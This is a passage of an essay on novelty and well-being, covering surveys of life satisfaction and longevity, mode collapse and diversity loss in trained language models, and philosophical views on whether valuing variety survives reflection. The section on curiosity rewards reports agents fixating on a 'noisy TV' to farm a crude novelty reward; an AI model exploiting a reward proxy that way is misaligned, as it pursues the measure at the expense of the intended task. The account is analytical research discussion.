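All these results depend on people using the numbers the same way from year to year. The review *Mark Fabian, A Theory of Subjective Wellbeing*, first published in *Utilitas*, mentions adaptation and "scale norming" among the problems in measuring well-being. Scale norming happens when people change what they mean by a rating.

Suppose a keen hiker rates her life 8 out of 10, then loses the use of her legs and rates it 4. Two years later she rates it 8 again. She may have found other things she loves as much as hiking. Or she may now use 10 for the best life available to someone who can't walk, in which case her life could still be worse than before by her old standard. The first is adaptation and the second is a change of scale, but she gives the same rating either way. Conversely, a lottery winner who gets to know richer people might raise her standard for a 10,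 so that her rating falls although she enjoys life as much as ever.

This makes apparently complete adaptation harder to interpret than lasting effects. If people tend to reset their scales after a disability, the true loss is probably larger than their ratings suggest. A mind built for the replay would be an extreme case. It might rate its one experience 10, but it would have no other experience to compare it with. To compare, we would have to rely on someone who had experienced other things, and that person might not have the same capacity for enjoyment.

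### Happy, meaningful and rich lives

Life-satisfaction surveys ask people how well their lives are going by their own standards, while other surveys ask what those standards are. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate, who also worked on the attention-and-meaning theory of boredom, argue that besides happy lives and meaningful lives there is a third kind of good life, which psychologists have neglected. They call it the psychologically rich life, and it contains "a variety of interesting and perspective-changing experiences".

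Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life* reports that Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life if they could have only one. Depending on the country, 49.7% to 69.9% chose the happy life and 14.2% to 38.5% chose the meaningful one. The psychologically rich life came last, with shares ranging from 6.7% in Singapore to 16.8% in Germany. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life*, a page about Oishi's project, raises the possibility that only people in highly developed countries value psychological richness. Singapore's low share doesn't fit that idea neatly, since it is one of the wealthiest countries in the world.

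Each option combined several qualities, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seems against the view that most people prize variety above happiness. *Individuals' Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, which reused the descriptions in a Swedish survey, describes the happy life as "happy, pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable" and the rich one as "psychologically rich, eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising". Someone who wanted an interesting life without drama had no good option. The happy life was stable, but its description didn't suggest that every day would be the same. People who chose it may well have imagined holidays, friends and grandchildren, so their choice doesn't commit them to accepting the replay.

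People also don't necessarily want as much happiness as they can get. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that societies differ widely in how much happiness people consider ideal, and that many don't rank happiness among their highest values. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) If somebody's ideal is moderate happiness, the replay doesn't give them what they want, even if they don't mind repetition.

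Oishi and colleagues also asked a less direct question: what 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans most regretted, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said richer. One person regretted not going to a four-year college and thought they had "missed out on some interesting experiences". Among the Koreans, 27.6% said happier and 37.4% said more meaningful.

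These shares are much higher than in the direct choice, and Scientific American treats them as a sign that people value richness more than they say. But Oishi, recalling the study in The Psychologist (2025), describes the answers as falling roughly into thirds, which is also what we would expect if people ticked one of the three boxes at random. Some people surely meant what they said, but a split this even is weak evidence about how many did. College might also have led to a better job or new friends, so regretting a missed chance to go doesn't show that people wanted new experiences for their own sake.

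### Whether richness is a separate thing

Some evidence suggests that variety can change without happiness changing. An article in The Psychologist describes students who spent a term abroad. They started with about the same scores as students who stayed on campus. By the end of the term they reported richer lives, but their scores for happiness and meaning hadn't changed, so measuring happiness alone would not have revealed a difference. The students had chosen to travel, though, and may have been unusually ready to benefit from it.

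Todd Kashdan, in *Psychological Richness*, doubts that psychological richness deserves a place beside happiness and meaning, although he has spent his career studying curiosity and wanted the idea to succeed. He compares a monk who has lived contentedly in one stone room for decades with a friend who keeps leaving good jobs for new adventures. He argues that asking the adventurer what she values shows what is good for her, but not that the monk is missing anything. He also notes that when Oishi's team let people describe an ideal life in their own words, they mentioned family, work, money, stability and peace, and that richness mostly appeared after researchers put it on a list.

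Kashdan relies partly on an unreviewed draft paper by other researchers. They object that if richness is good in itself, a war or the death of a loved one should improve a life as long as the experience is interesting and changes the person's outlook. Oishi and Westgate could answer that such a life might be richer but worse overall, because it would lose more in happiness than it gained in richness. They would still have to accept that the added richness made the life better in one respect. Most of us would keep at least one of our awful experiences but give up several others.

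The draft also reanalysed the answers to the original questionnaire with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If richness were one thing, most of the questions should form one group. Several methods found four or five groups, with questions about novelty in one and questions about boredom in another. A question about having many difficult experiences had little connection to the rest, but that question isn't in the final 17-question version. The reanalysis also found that richness differs from openness to experience, a standard personality trait, but the statistical model behind this finding was noisy.

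Later studies haven't settled how many groups there are. Zhao, Davey and Wan (2024), in *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China*, found two using data from 1,794 high school students, while an Italian study, *The psychologically rich life questionnaire*, found one. For the replay case, the possible split between novelty and boredom matters more than the number of groups. A person who scored low on both boredom and novelty would resemble the replay's inhabitants, and a single richness score would hide that unusual combination.

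Konishi, Kimura and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being*, surveyed 11,041 people in Japan to see whether psychological richness predicts anything that life satisfaction and meaning don't. Of the three, richness had the strongest association with positive feelings (0.16, compared with 0.13 for life satisfaction and 0.07 for meaning), after adjusting each for the other two and for age, gender, marital status and income. This comparison is partly circular, because the richness questionnaire includes a question about whether people are bored with their lives, and the measure of positive feelings includes one about whether their lives are interesting.

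The result for coping is more informative, because the questions about coping don't mention interest or boredom. The association with confidence in coping when things go wrong was 0.16 for richness, 0.08 for meaning and 0.03 for life satisfaction. People with richer lives also reported slightly more physical symptoms (an association of only 0.02) and more dissatisfaction with their social contacts. Konishi and colleagues suggest that a rich life may involve trade-offs, but everybody answered only once, so it is equally possible that illness changes how people see the world.

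*The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, a 2026 paper on social media posts, cites evidence that acquaintances' ratings of how rich someone's life is agree with the person's own about as well as they do for happiness or meaning. This is some evidence that people aren't just flattering themselves. The emotions that accompany richness are less certain. In its first study, *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* (2026) linked rich lives with passion, delight, grief and a lack of dejection. Only grief clearly reappeared in the second study, which added thrill and compassion. If grief is typical of a rich life, a civilization that repeats only its best moment would lose grief as well as variety, though some people wouldn't miss the grief.

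People who want psychologically rich lives can be satisfied with the ones they have. *The construct of psychologically rich life in Estonia*, a study of 231 people, found that those who preferred a rich life reported the most life satisfaction, positive emotion and meaning. Perhaps contented people feel safe enough to want surprises. The sample is small, so the pattern may also be due to chance.

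### Living to 120, or forever

Many people say they would turn down extra years of life, as one might expect if they feared that a long life would become tedious. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said they would want the treatments and 56% said they wouldn't, but 68% thought that most other people would. In the same year, Nick Dragojlovic reported that 59% of Canadians would want to live to 120 if science made it possible. The two countries may differ, but probably not by that much, and the surveys described the prospect differently.

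How long people want to live depends heavily on whether they would stay healthy. In a 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans by Yolanda Donner and colleagues, about three-quarters wanted to live to 120 or longer if guaranteed good health, compared with fewer than three-fifths without the guarantee. This suggests that much of the reluctance comes from imagining decades of illness, but not all of it, since about a quarter still declined with the guarantee.

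In 2018, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked people in many countries how long they would ideally live. The median answer was 90. With an imaginary pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120. People whose only objection to a long life was old age should have asked for much more. But 120 may not be a considered limit. The longest human life on record is 122 years, and people may have picked the highest age they had heard of.

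Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey (2021) asked 911 American adults whether they would use a treatment that let them live forever at a fixed age. About 33% said yes, 42% said no and 25% weren't sure. Willingness didn't differ between younger and older groups, so people who had lived for 70 years seemed no more tired of life than students.

Boredom doesn't stand out among the reasons people give for refusing a longer life. Helena Karppinen and colleagues (2012) asked people over 75 in Helsinki whether they wanted to live to 100, and about a third did. The others mainly feared becoming a burden, falling ill, losing their independence or being lonely. Some thought such a life would be meaningless, and boredom may be part of what they meant. Many of those who wanted to reach 100 were curious about what would happen next, or hoped to see their grandchildren grow up. The Pew survey concentrated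 on social consequences, and about two-thirds of respondents agreed that longer lives would strain natural resources. Neither survey reports what share of people would refuse because they expected to be bored.

That gap matters because Bernard Williams's argument is about what would happen after centuries, and a healthy 120-year-old would be much younger than Elina Makropulos. A 40-year-old respondent can perhaps imagine 80 more years by thinking about her grandparents. She has nothing comparable for a thousand years, so she may answer from a film she has seen or a general feeling about what is natural. "Forever" is also ambiguous, since some people may assume they could still choose to die and others that they couldn't.

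People may also choose differently from how they answer surveys. Most people say in surveys that they prefer a stable, happy life to a surprising one, but nearly all of O'Brien's participants chose a new city tour over repeating one. The same may be true of long life. In 1998, Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year in their current health they would give up in exchange for excellent health. About two-thirds would give up no more than a month. This choice was also hypothetical, but the patients knew what being old and ill was like, and they valued their remaining time more than the surveys of healthy adults would suggest.

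In practice, people get extra life a little at a time. Someone might say in a survey that she doesn't want to live for 500 years, then accept treatment at 90, at 120 and at every later age because she always has plans for next year. Her survey answer and her later choices would conflict, and it isn't obvious which we should trust. She answers the survey with the whole life in mind, but before she has lived any of the extra years. At 120 she knows what her life is like, but she is deciding about only a small part of what remains.

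## Whether trained artificial systems keep or lose variety

Engineers train artificial systems to maximize scores, and researchers can then measure how varied the systems' behaviour is. These measurements give us evidence about what optimization does to variety, which is useful because researchers can't survey anyone for a thousand years or put a person in the replay case. The measurements don't show whether any machine is bored, because a system can repeat itself or seek out new things without feeling anything.

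### Rewarding surprise

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Some tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random may never earn any. One remedy is a curiosity reward. The agent predicts what it will observe next and receives more reward the worse its prediction is. As its predictions improve, familiar places stop yielding this reward and the agent moves on.

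In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues trained an agent with curiosity as its only reward. It crossed a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, and in the shooting game *VizDoom* it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried curiosity alone in 54 games and other environments. It worked surprisingly well, probably because a player who survives and advances usually sees more that is new.

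However, some things never become predictable. Suppose a new corridor gives an agent a reward of 10 on the first visit, 5 on the second and 2.5 on the third, while a screen of random static gives it 4 every time. By the third visit, the agent gets more reward from watching the screen, and it can keep watching forever. Burda and colleagues found that adding a "noisy TV" like this drastically slowed learning.

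Pathak's agent was partly protected because it was designed to ignore whatever its actions couldn't affect. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a test that defeated this method by giving the agent a remote control, so that the static depended on its actions.

The oldest remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making prediction errors, as in the learning-progress theory of human curiosity. Another is to reward it for visiting places it has rarely been, though this is hard when it almost never sees exactly the same thing twice. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) compares several methods in mazes that contain a noisy TV. Agents with no curiosity reward scored 7.3 on average, and agents with simple curiosity scored 5.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. Agents with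 "episodic curiosity", which rewards observations far from those already in memory, scored 16.3. Other remedies have helped less. An agent using the remedy in *Beyond Surprise* (2023) scored 0.9 in a noisy-TV maze, compared with 0.85 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

The noisy TV is a real case of an optimizer exploiting a crude measure of novelty. Even a reward for learning wouldn't preserve variety forever in an unchanging world, because the reward would fall to zero once the agent had learned everything it could.

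### Why a chatbot repeats its jokes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a "base model". They then usually train it to imitate example answers, and after that to produce answers that people prefer. This last stage often uses a reward that scores each answer separately. If one coffee joke scores 0.91 and a hundred others score 0.90, the model gets the highest average by always telling the first joke. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse". *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that quality checks on single answers can't detect it, because each repeated answer may be excellent.

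If several jokes tied for the highest score, a maximizer could tell any mixture of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training tends to favour one anyway. In their simplified model, the probabilities *p* of two answers change according to

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where *a* is an answer's reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model tells two equally good jokes, worth 1 each, 50% and 30% of the time, and a bad joke worth 0 the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so *a* is 0.2 for both good jokes. The first joke gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, so the more common joke pulls ahead although it is no better. This depends on there being a worse answer to move away from. If all three jokes were equally good, *a* would be zero for each and nothing would change.

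Sinha and colleagues correct the imbalance by dividing each answer's reward by how often the model currently gives that answer. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, standard training settled on one, while the corrected version used all four.

Developers usually also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the best policy under such a penalty never completely rules out an answer that was possible at the start. The new probability of answer *i* is proportional to

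(starting probability of *i*) × e^(reward of *i*/τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely when τ is 1, but about 22,000 times as likely when τ is 0.1. The penalty therefore prevents complete collapse, but it may leave very little variety.

Under this formula, equally rewarded answers keep their starting proportions. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters change these proportions because they favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. In their theory, training raises the starting probabilities of equally good answers to a power γ greater than 1, then rescales them to add up to 100%. If γ were 5,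 three jokes with starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at about 97%, 3% and 0.01%.

Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of this "typicality bias" may be a reasonable preference for clearer writing, though that preference would reduce variety just as much.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on what real users had asked. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

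Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those of random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of those random pairs responded to different requests, so they had little reason to be alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

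Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined Jiang's best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor (18.4%) or a pickpocket (16.4%), and smaller numbers used glaciers, candles and other images. Many of the rarer images came from answers that offered several metaphors.

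People also often describe time as a river in their writing, so the models may just reflect what people say. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them. The right comparison is also unclear. Each request starts a new conversation, so the model can't remember its previous answers. One person whose memory vanished after every answer might choose the river 50 times, but 50 different people probably wouldn't.

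### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task. The table shows the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's variety.

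| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety occurred before any reward was used, when the Think version learned to copy examples written by only two other models. RL-Zero, which learned only from rewards, kept nearly all its variety. These results suggest that reward maximization did not cause most of the sameness. However, RL-Zero had no reward for creative writing, and its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while the other two versions' stories did so more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero may therefore have kept its variety in stories partly because it had learned so little about writing them.

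Other models lose variety at a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research in which imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning.

Some of the variety that models lose in training consists of mistakes, and losing it does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues found that when they counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that among answers that met a quality threshold, preference-trained models produced more variety than base models or models trained only by imitation. Further training also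 does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

Users can also recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, with the probability of each. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may be unnecessary, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well.

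Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective prompts reduced the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a finished model can't solve the problem alone. But they mainly tested switching off the model's written reasoning, which did not increase variety. Their result doesn't rule out other methods, such as asking the model for a list.

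### Two copies in conversation

When Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk freely, the conversations usually moved from consciousness and philosophy to mutual gratitude, then to spiritual themes, emoji and near-silence. In the model's system card (May 2025), quoted in Nautilus, Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that the pattern appeared in more than 90% of these conversations.

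Anthropic reports that when the copies could end their conversations, they did so at around the seventh turn on average, typically after the philosophy and gratitude but before the spiritual stage. The most repetitive part of the pattern therefore appeared mainly when the conversation had to continue. The model had presumably learned from many human conversations that end with thanks, so stopping there doesn't show that it disliked repetition.

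Later tests still found favourite themes, but these differed between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, at about 35% of conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, at about 46%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50%. The 35% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 90%, because a conversation can touch on a theme without having it as its main topic.

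Ko and Geiping found something similar in models other than Anthropic's. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial subjects, and each model drifted towards its own characteristic style whatever the subject. This may be because each copy returns a slightly exaggerated version of what it receives. If every reply made some tendency 10% stronger, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. No reward guides the models during these conversations, so feedback can cause drift without a maximizer.

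### From trained models to maximizers

The language-model results give the maximizer argument some support. A reward that scores each answer separately gives the model no reason to vary its answers, and the mathematics of training can favour one of several equally good options. Variety survived when Sinha and colleagues changed the reward to penalize common answers, as expected if a maximizer keeps variety only when its measure of value favours variety.

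But a training reward only roughly approximates what people value. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of several answers to the same request. Automated scores matched the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A model trained on such scores could settle on one answer because of a scoring error, even if people had no favourite.

The amount of variety also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable words. If temperature applied to whole jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a setting of 1 would leave those probabilities unchanged. At 0.6, the setting Karouzos and colleagues used, they would become about 73%, 23% and 4%, and at 0 the model would always tell the first joke. The same trained model can therefore look varied or repetitive depending on its temperature.

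A model can also produce narrow output without preferring narrowness. A paperclip maximizer compares possible futures and picks the one with the most paperclips, whereas a model that keeps comparing time to a river is answering one request at a time. If it wanted a world with only river metaphors, we would expect it to resist producing others, but it will usually offer several when asked for a list.

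## Whether the value of novelty would survive reflection

People can want something and later decide that they were wrong to want it. The wish for new experiences might be a mistake of this kind. To find out, we would need to know what people would value after idealized reflection, that is, if they were better informed, thought more clearly and had time to consider.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes such reflection to specify what goal people should give a superintelligent machine. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would agree on wanting if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

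The wish to be a better person can overrule what someone wants now. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he is protecting other people, but he is acting out of hatred and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Reflection could strengthen or weaken the wish for novelty. O'Brien found that people usually enjoy seeing a film or an exhibit again more than they expect, and better-informed people would know this. Some people wish they were more adventurous, while others wish they were more easily satisfied.

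Our reflective selves might also approve of the replay for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which it is 80% likely that our remote future selves attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons that escape us. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not a good reason to fill everyone's life with them. He also thinks that steering humanity into one narrow kind of future should require more agreement than ruling one out, and few futures are narrower than the replay. But he partly withdrew these rules before finishing the document, because they could make it too hard to correct the designers' first attempt.

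He gives today's reactions less weight than one might expect. He writes that if Americans of 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He considers it guaranteed that humanity's future, however good, will contain something that horrifies us. If so, our horror at the replay is weak evidence of what we would think after reflection, yet *Value is Fragile* relies heavily on that horror.

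### Many ways to become wiser

Reflection can settle the question only if it leads to a definite answer. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that it does. He examines the view that a thing is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. People can check a method of telling the time against the right time, but on this view there are no independent facts about value against which to check a procedure for idealizing a person. Whatever the right procedure produces is the right answer, so people have to pick the procedure first.

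One of his examples is close to the replay case. Suppose people who use a bliss machine usually come to see bliss as the highest good, because their brains receive strong reward signals. A woman who cares about many things besides pleasure learns that the machine would have the same effect on her. Her reflective self will favour bliss if her idealized reflection includes a session in the machine, but may go on wanting friendship, discovery and variety if it doesn't. She might learn from the session how good bliss is, or she might just become addicted and be glad of it.

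More facts won't help her, because she already knows what the machine will do. The order of her experiences may matter too. She might try the machine first and lose interest in exploring, or explore for a thousand years first and come to love discovery too much to want the machine.

Someone deciding how to reflect on her values could use whichever procedure she trusts now. But people are often torn about how to make up their minds, and a procedure they trust might lock in their present beliefs before they have learned much. She could instead ask which procedure her idealized self would choose, but Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting procedure to vote on which voting procedure is best. Any limit on reflection also seems arbitrary to him. If ten copies of him thought for a thousand years, he would wonder why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

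Reflective selves might still agree about a lot. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, and he thinks this is enough to make brick-eating a mistake for him. The replay might be the same kind of mistake, but the fact that some of his friends accept it suggests otherwise. In the essay that mentions these friends, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track across the city, then split and end far apart. Someone who values variety and someone who values only pleasure will agree about most weekends, because variety usually brings pleasure. Their views diverge on the replay, so their agreement about weekends tells us little about it.

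Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to choose their values rather than discover them. He thinks a person could reject an idealized self even if every procedure for reflection produced the same one. If so, there may be no answer to whether people would still value novelty after reflection until they decide, though they can still decide for good or bad reasons.

### An end, a fault or a tool

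Yudkowsky's defence of novelty starts from the fact that a desire can outlive its purpose. Sex evolved because it produces children, but people still enjoy it when they use birth control. *In Praise of Boredom* treats the taste for novelty the same way, as a means of exploring that became an end in itself. If people valued novelty only as a means, they should be happy to exchange it for a better one.

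In comments on his blog, Yudkowsky guessed that evolved aliens had a medium chance of wanting a steady trickle of novelty, compared with a high chance of feeling something like pleasure and pain and a low chance of having a sense of humour. He thought a paperclip maximizer had only a low chance of wanting novelty. He reasoned that nervous systems commonly get used to things, and that people try to turn this tendency into a moral value. One reader complained that he had stated his opinions without arguing for them. If he is right, people who no longer got used to anything might stop caring about novelty.

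The philosopher David Pearce wants to get rid of boredom. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) sets out a plan to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. In an interview on his website, HedWeb, Pearce says that all that matters ethically is to prevent and finally abolish experiences that feel worse than neutral. Boredom and disappointment are such experiences, so on this view both should be abolished.

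Pearce still wants people's feelings to vary, though. He told the interview site What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher? that as a teenager he was entranced to learn that direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres doesn't wear off. He thought everyone could be perpetually happy, but nobody shared his enthusiasm, and he came to believe that minds must stay sensitive to information. He now proposes "gradients" of bliss, so that bad news, for example, might feel slightly less wonderful than good news. In another interview on HedWeb, he imagines superintelligent minds exploring billions of unfamiliar kinds of consciousness. He also argues that states high in dopamine can widen the range of actions an animal finds rewarding. If he is right, people without boredom might lead more varied lives than we do.

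The online essay *Utopic Nightmares* goes further. It accepts that boredom has been useful, partly because it drives science forward, but argues that once new technology can hardly improve anyone's life, people could edit boredom out or control when they felt it. The essay compares this to the way people already avoid company that makes them miserable. It adds that if controlling our emotions made life too predictable to be exciting, we could change our need for unpredictability too.

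The essay then supposes that a society gives everyone the best possible genes and upbringing, and concludes that everyone would turn out identical. The author was horrified by this at first, but blames the reaction on a bias towards what is normal. One reader asked why some variation couldn't be harmless. Another suggested that people might enjoy having friends who aren't clones of themselves, and the author wondered whether producing that enjoyment directly would be enough. This answer would work against almost any objection. A widow who wanted to keep missing her husband could have that wish removed too. Someone who thinks only happiness matters can accept this, but the argument gives nobody else a reason to agree.

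A third view is that novelty matters only because it leads to other things, such as learning, achievement or contact with reality. For example, in an exchange under *Utopic Nightmares*, a reader who counted creativity among their ultimate values said that living in a steady state was morally equivalent to death. The author asked whether, if exciting truths ever ran out, the reader would accept a way to feel exactly the same thrill directly. The reader said they would rather die, and compared the direct thrill to a drug that brings endless happiness but cuts people off from reality. This reader seems to want real discoveries and to see little value in the feeling of novelty without them.

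In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the value of novelty was widely shared, pointing to people who are happy to keep winning in the same way. If they want new things mainly for status, their interest in novelty might not survive in a world where it impressed nobody. Another reader saw no reason to refuse pure pleasure once nobody else needed help.

A third distinguished people who happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times from people who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and asked whether the two groups should split the available resources equally. The *Mario Kart* players could then enjoy themselves for longer, because their fun uses less energy. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives up the idea that repetition would be a loss for everyone.

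One reply to Hanson was that people may hold novelty as an ideal for life in general, even if they don't act on it every day. The evidence points the other way. Few people in Oishi's surveys chose the psychologically rich life, which favours Hanson, but nearly all of O'Brien's participants chose to tour a new city rather than repeat a tour.

### Changing the feeling or the situation

*Against Against Boredom* is a reply to *Utopic Nightmares*. In its toy model, an agent's pleasure at each step is a constant plus the increase in the number of future states it could reach. Suppose that number goes from 10 to 12 to 13 and then stays there. With a constant of −1, the agent's pleasure is 1, then 0, then −1 forever. With a constant of +1, it is 3, then 2, then 1 forever. The higher constant makes the agent happy, but the number of states it could reach is still 13. The essay concludes that eliminating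 boredom would make people feel better without improving their well-being.

This assumes that well-being is something other than feeling good, which Pearce denies. The model also measures well-being by the futures an agent could reach, not by those it experiences. It therefore explains what is wrong with losing options but not what is wrong with repetition, since a civilization that could do anything but always chose to replay its best moment could score as highly as one that tried everything.

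The essay's more practical argument is that people shouldn't remove boredom until they are sure why they have it, and that people who are content with boredom might never grow further. *Utopic Nightmares* answered that humanity could wait until it understood the consequences, and that growth might eventually bring too little benefit to be worth pursuing. A commenter objected that people can know they have reached the best possible state only by exploring far enough away from it. The author replied that people could redefine what counts as best so that whatever state they were in qualified. But that would raise their measure of how good their state was without improving it, which was the original complaint.

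Another commenter thought the editing was unnecessary. We can prevent pain without removing anyone's ability to feel it, by making a world in which nothing painful happens. We can likewise prevent boredom by filling the world with interesting things, though this would work only for as long as the interesting things lasted.

### Does its origin discredit it?

One could also argue from evolution that people's love of novelty is no evidence of its value. Natural selection favoured animals that explored, and it would have done so whether or not new experiences were good in themselves. The curious mink in bare cages fit this explanation, since their curiosity presumably didn't depend on any belief about what makes a life good.

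But the same argument would discredit love, because selection also favoured parents who cared for their children. It would also discredit pleasure, on which Pearce relies. A hedonist could answer that we know from feeling pleasure that it is good, whatever caused it, but a parent could say much the same about love.

Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that everything people say about value has a physical cause, and that this doesn't devalue what they care about. If there is no independent truth about value, evolution can't have led us away from it.

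Learning where a desire came from can still change it. Carlsmith describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would give it up if she realized she only wanted to impress her friend Beatrice. A man who buys a new car every year might react similarly if he learned he was competing with his neighbours. A woman who loves learning about unfamiliar subjects probably wouldn't stop if she learned that curiosity once helped her ancestors find food. Knowing its origins might therefore remove the part of novelty-seeking that Hanson describes and leave the part Yudkowsky wants to protect.

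A more promising version of the argument targets our reaction to the replay. If boredom evolved to warn people that they may be missing something better, we may be unable to imagine the best possible experience without suspecting that a better one exists. The replay would repel us because we hadn't fully accepted that nothing could be better. Yudkowsky could point again to birth control, since people still want sex when they know it won't produce a child. But the comparison would support his view only if the wish for novelty also persisted in people who really believed there was nothing better to find.

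### Being glad afterwards

In HedWeb's *Objections*, Pearce considers the worry that humanity might get stuck in a state better than the present but far from the best possible. He takes the worry seriously, but asks by whose standards the state would fall short, since its blissful inhabitants would presumably have no complaint.

Their gladness shows that they aren't suffering, but it isn't evidence that they chose well. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into becoming a paperclip maximizer could probably also make you think of the brainwashing as enlightenment. "Self-ratification is too cheap," he writes. Any successful change to a person's values tends to make them approve of the new values, so their approval can't be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

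The same point counts against present disapproval of the change, because that disapproval comes from the brain the change would replace. When a reader of Yudkowsky's blog insisted that he would be horrified by a strange future for as long as he pleased, the next commenter replied that this might not be very long. Defenders of the replay could give Yudkowsky the same reply.

A fairer test would let someone live without boredom for a year, get her boredom back, and then say whether she wanted to lose it again. The return would have to be automatic, because she might see no reason to ask for it. Jhana meditators do something like this, and they still value stillness after their ordinary interests return. This gives Pearce some support, although few of them want only stillness. Williams would object that a person without boredom stops noticing what her life lacks, but the woman in the trial could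 notice it afterwards. Thompson suggests that some people might not be disposed to boredom, which makes the trial less artificial.

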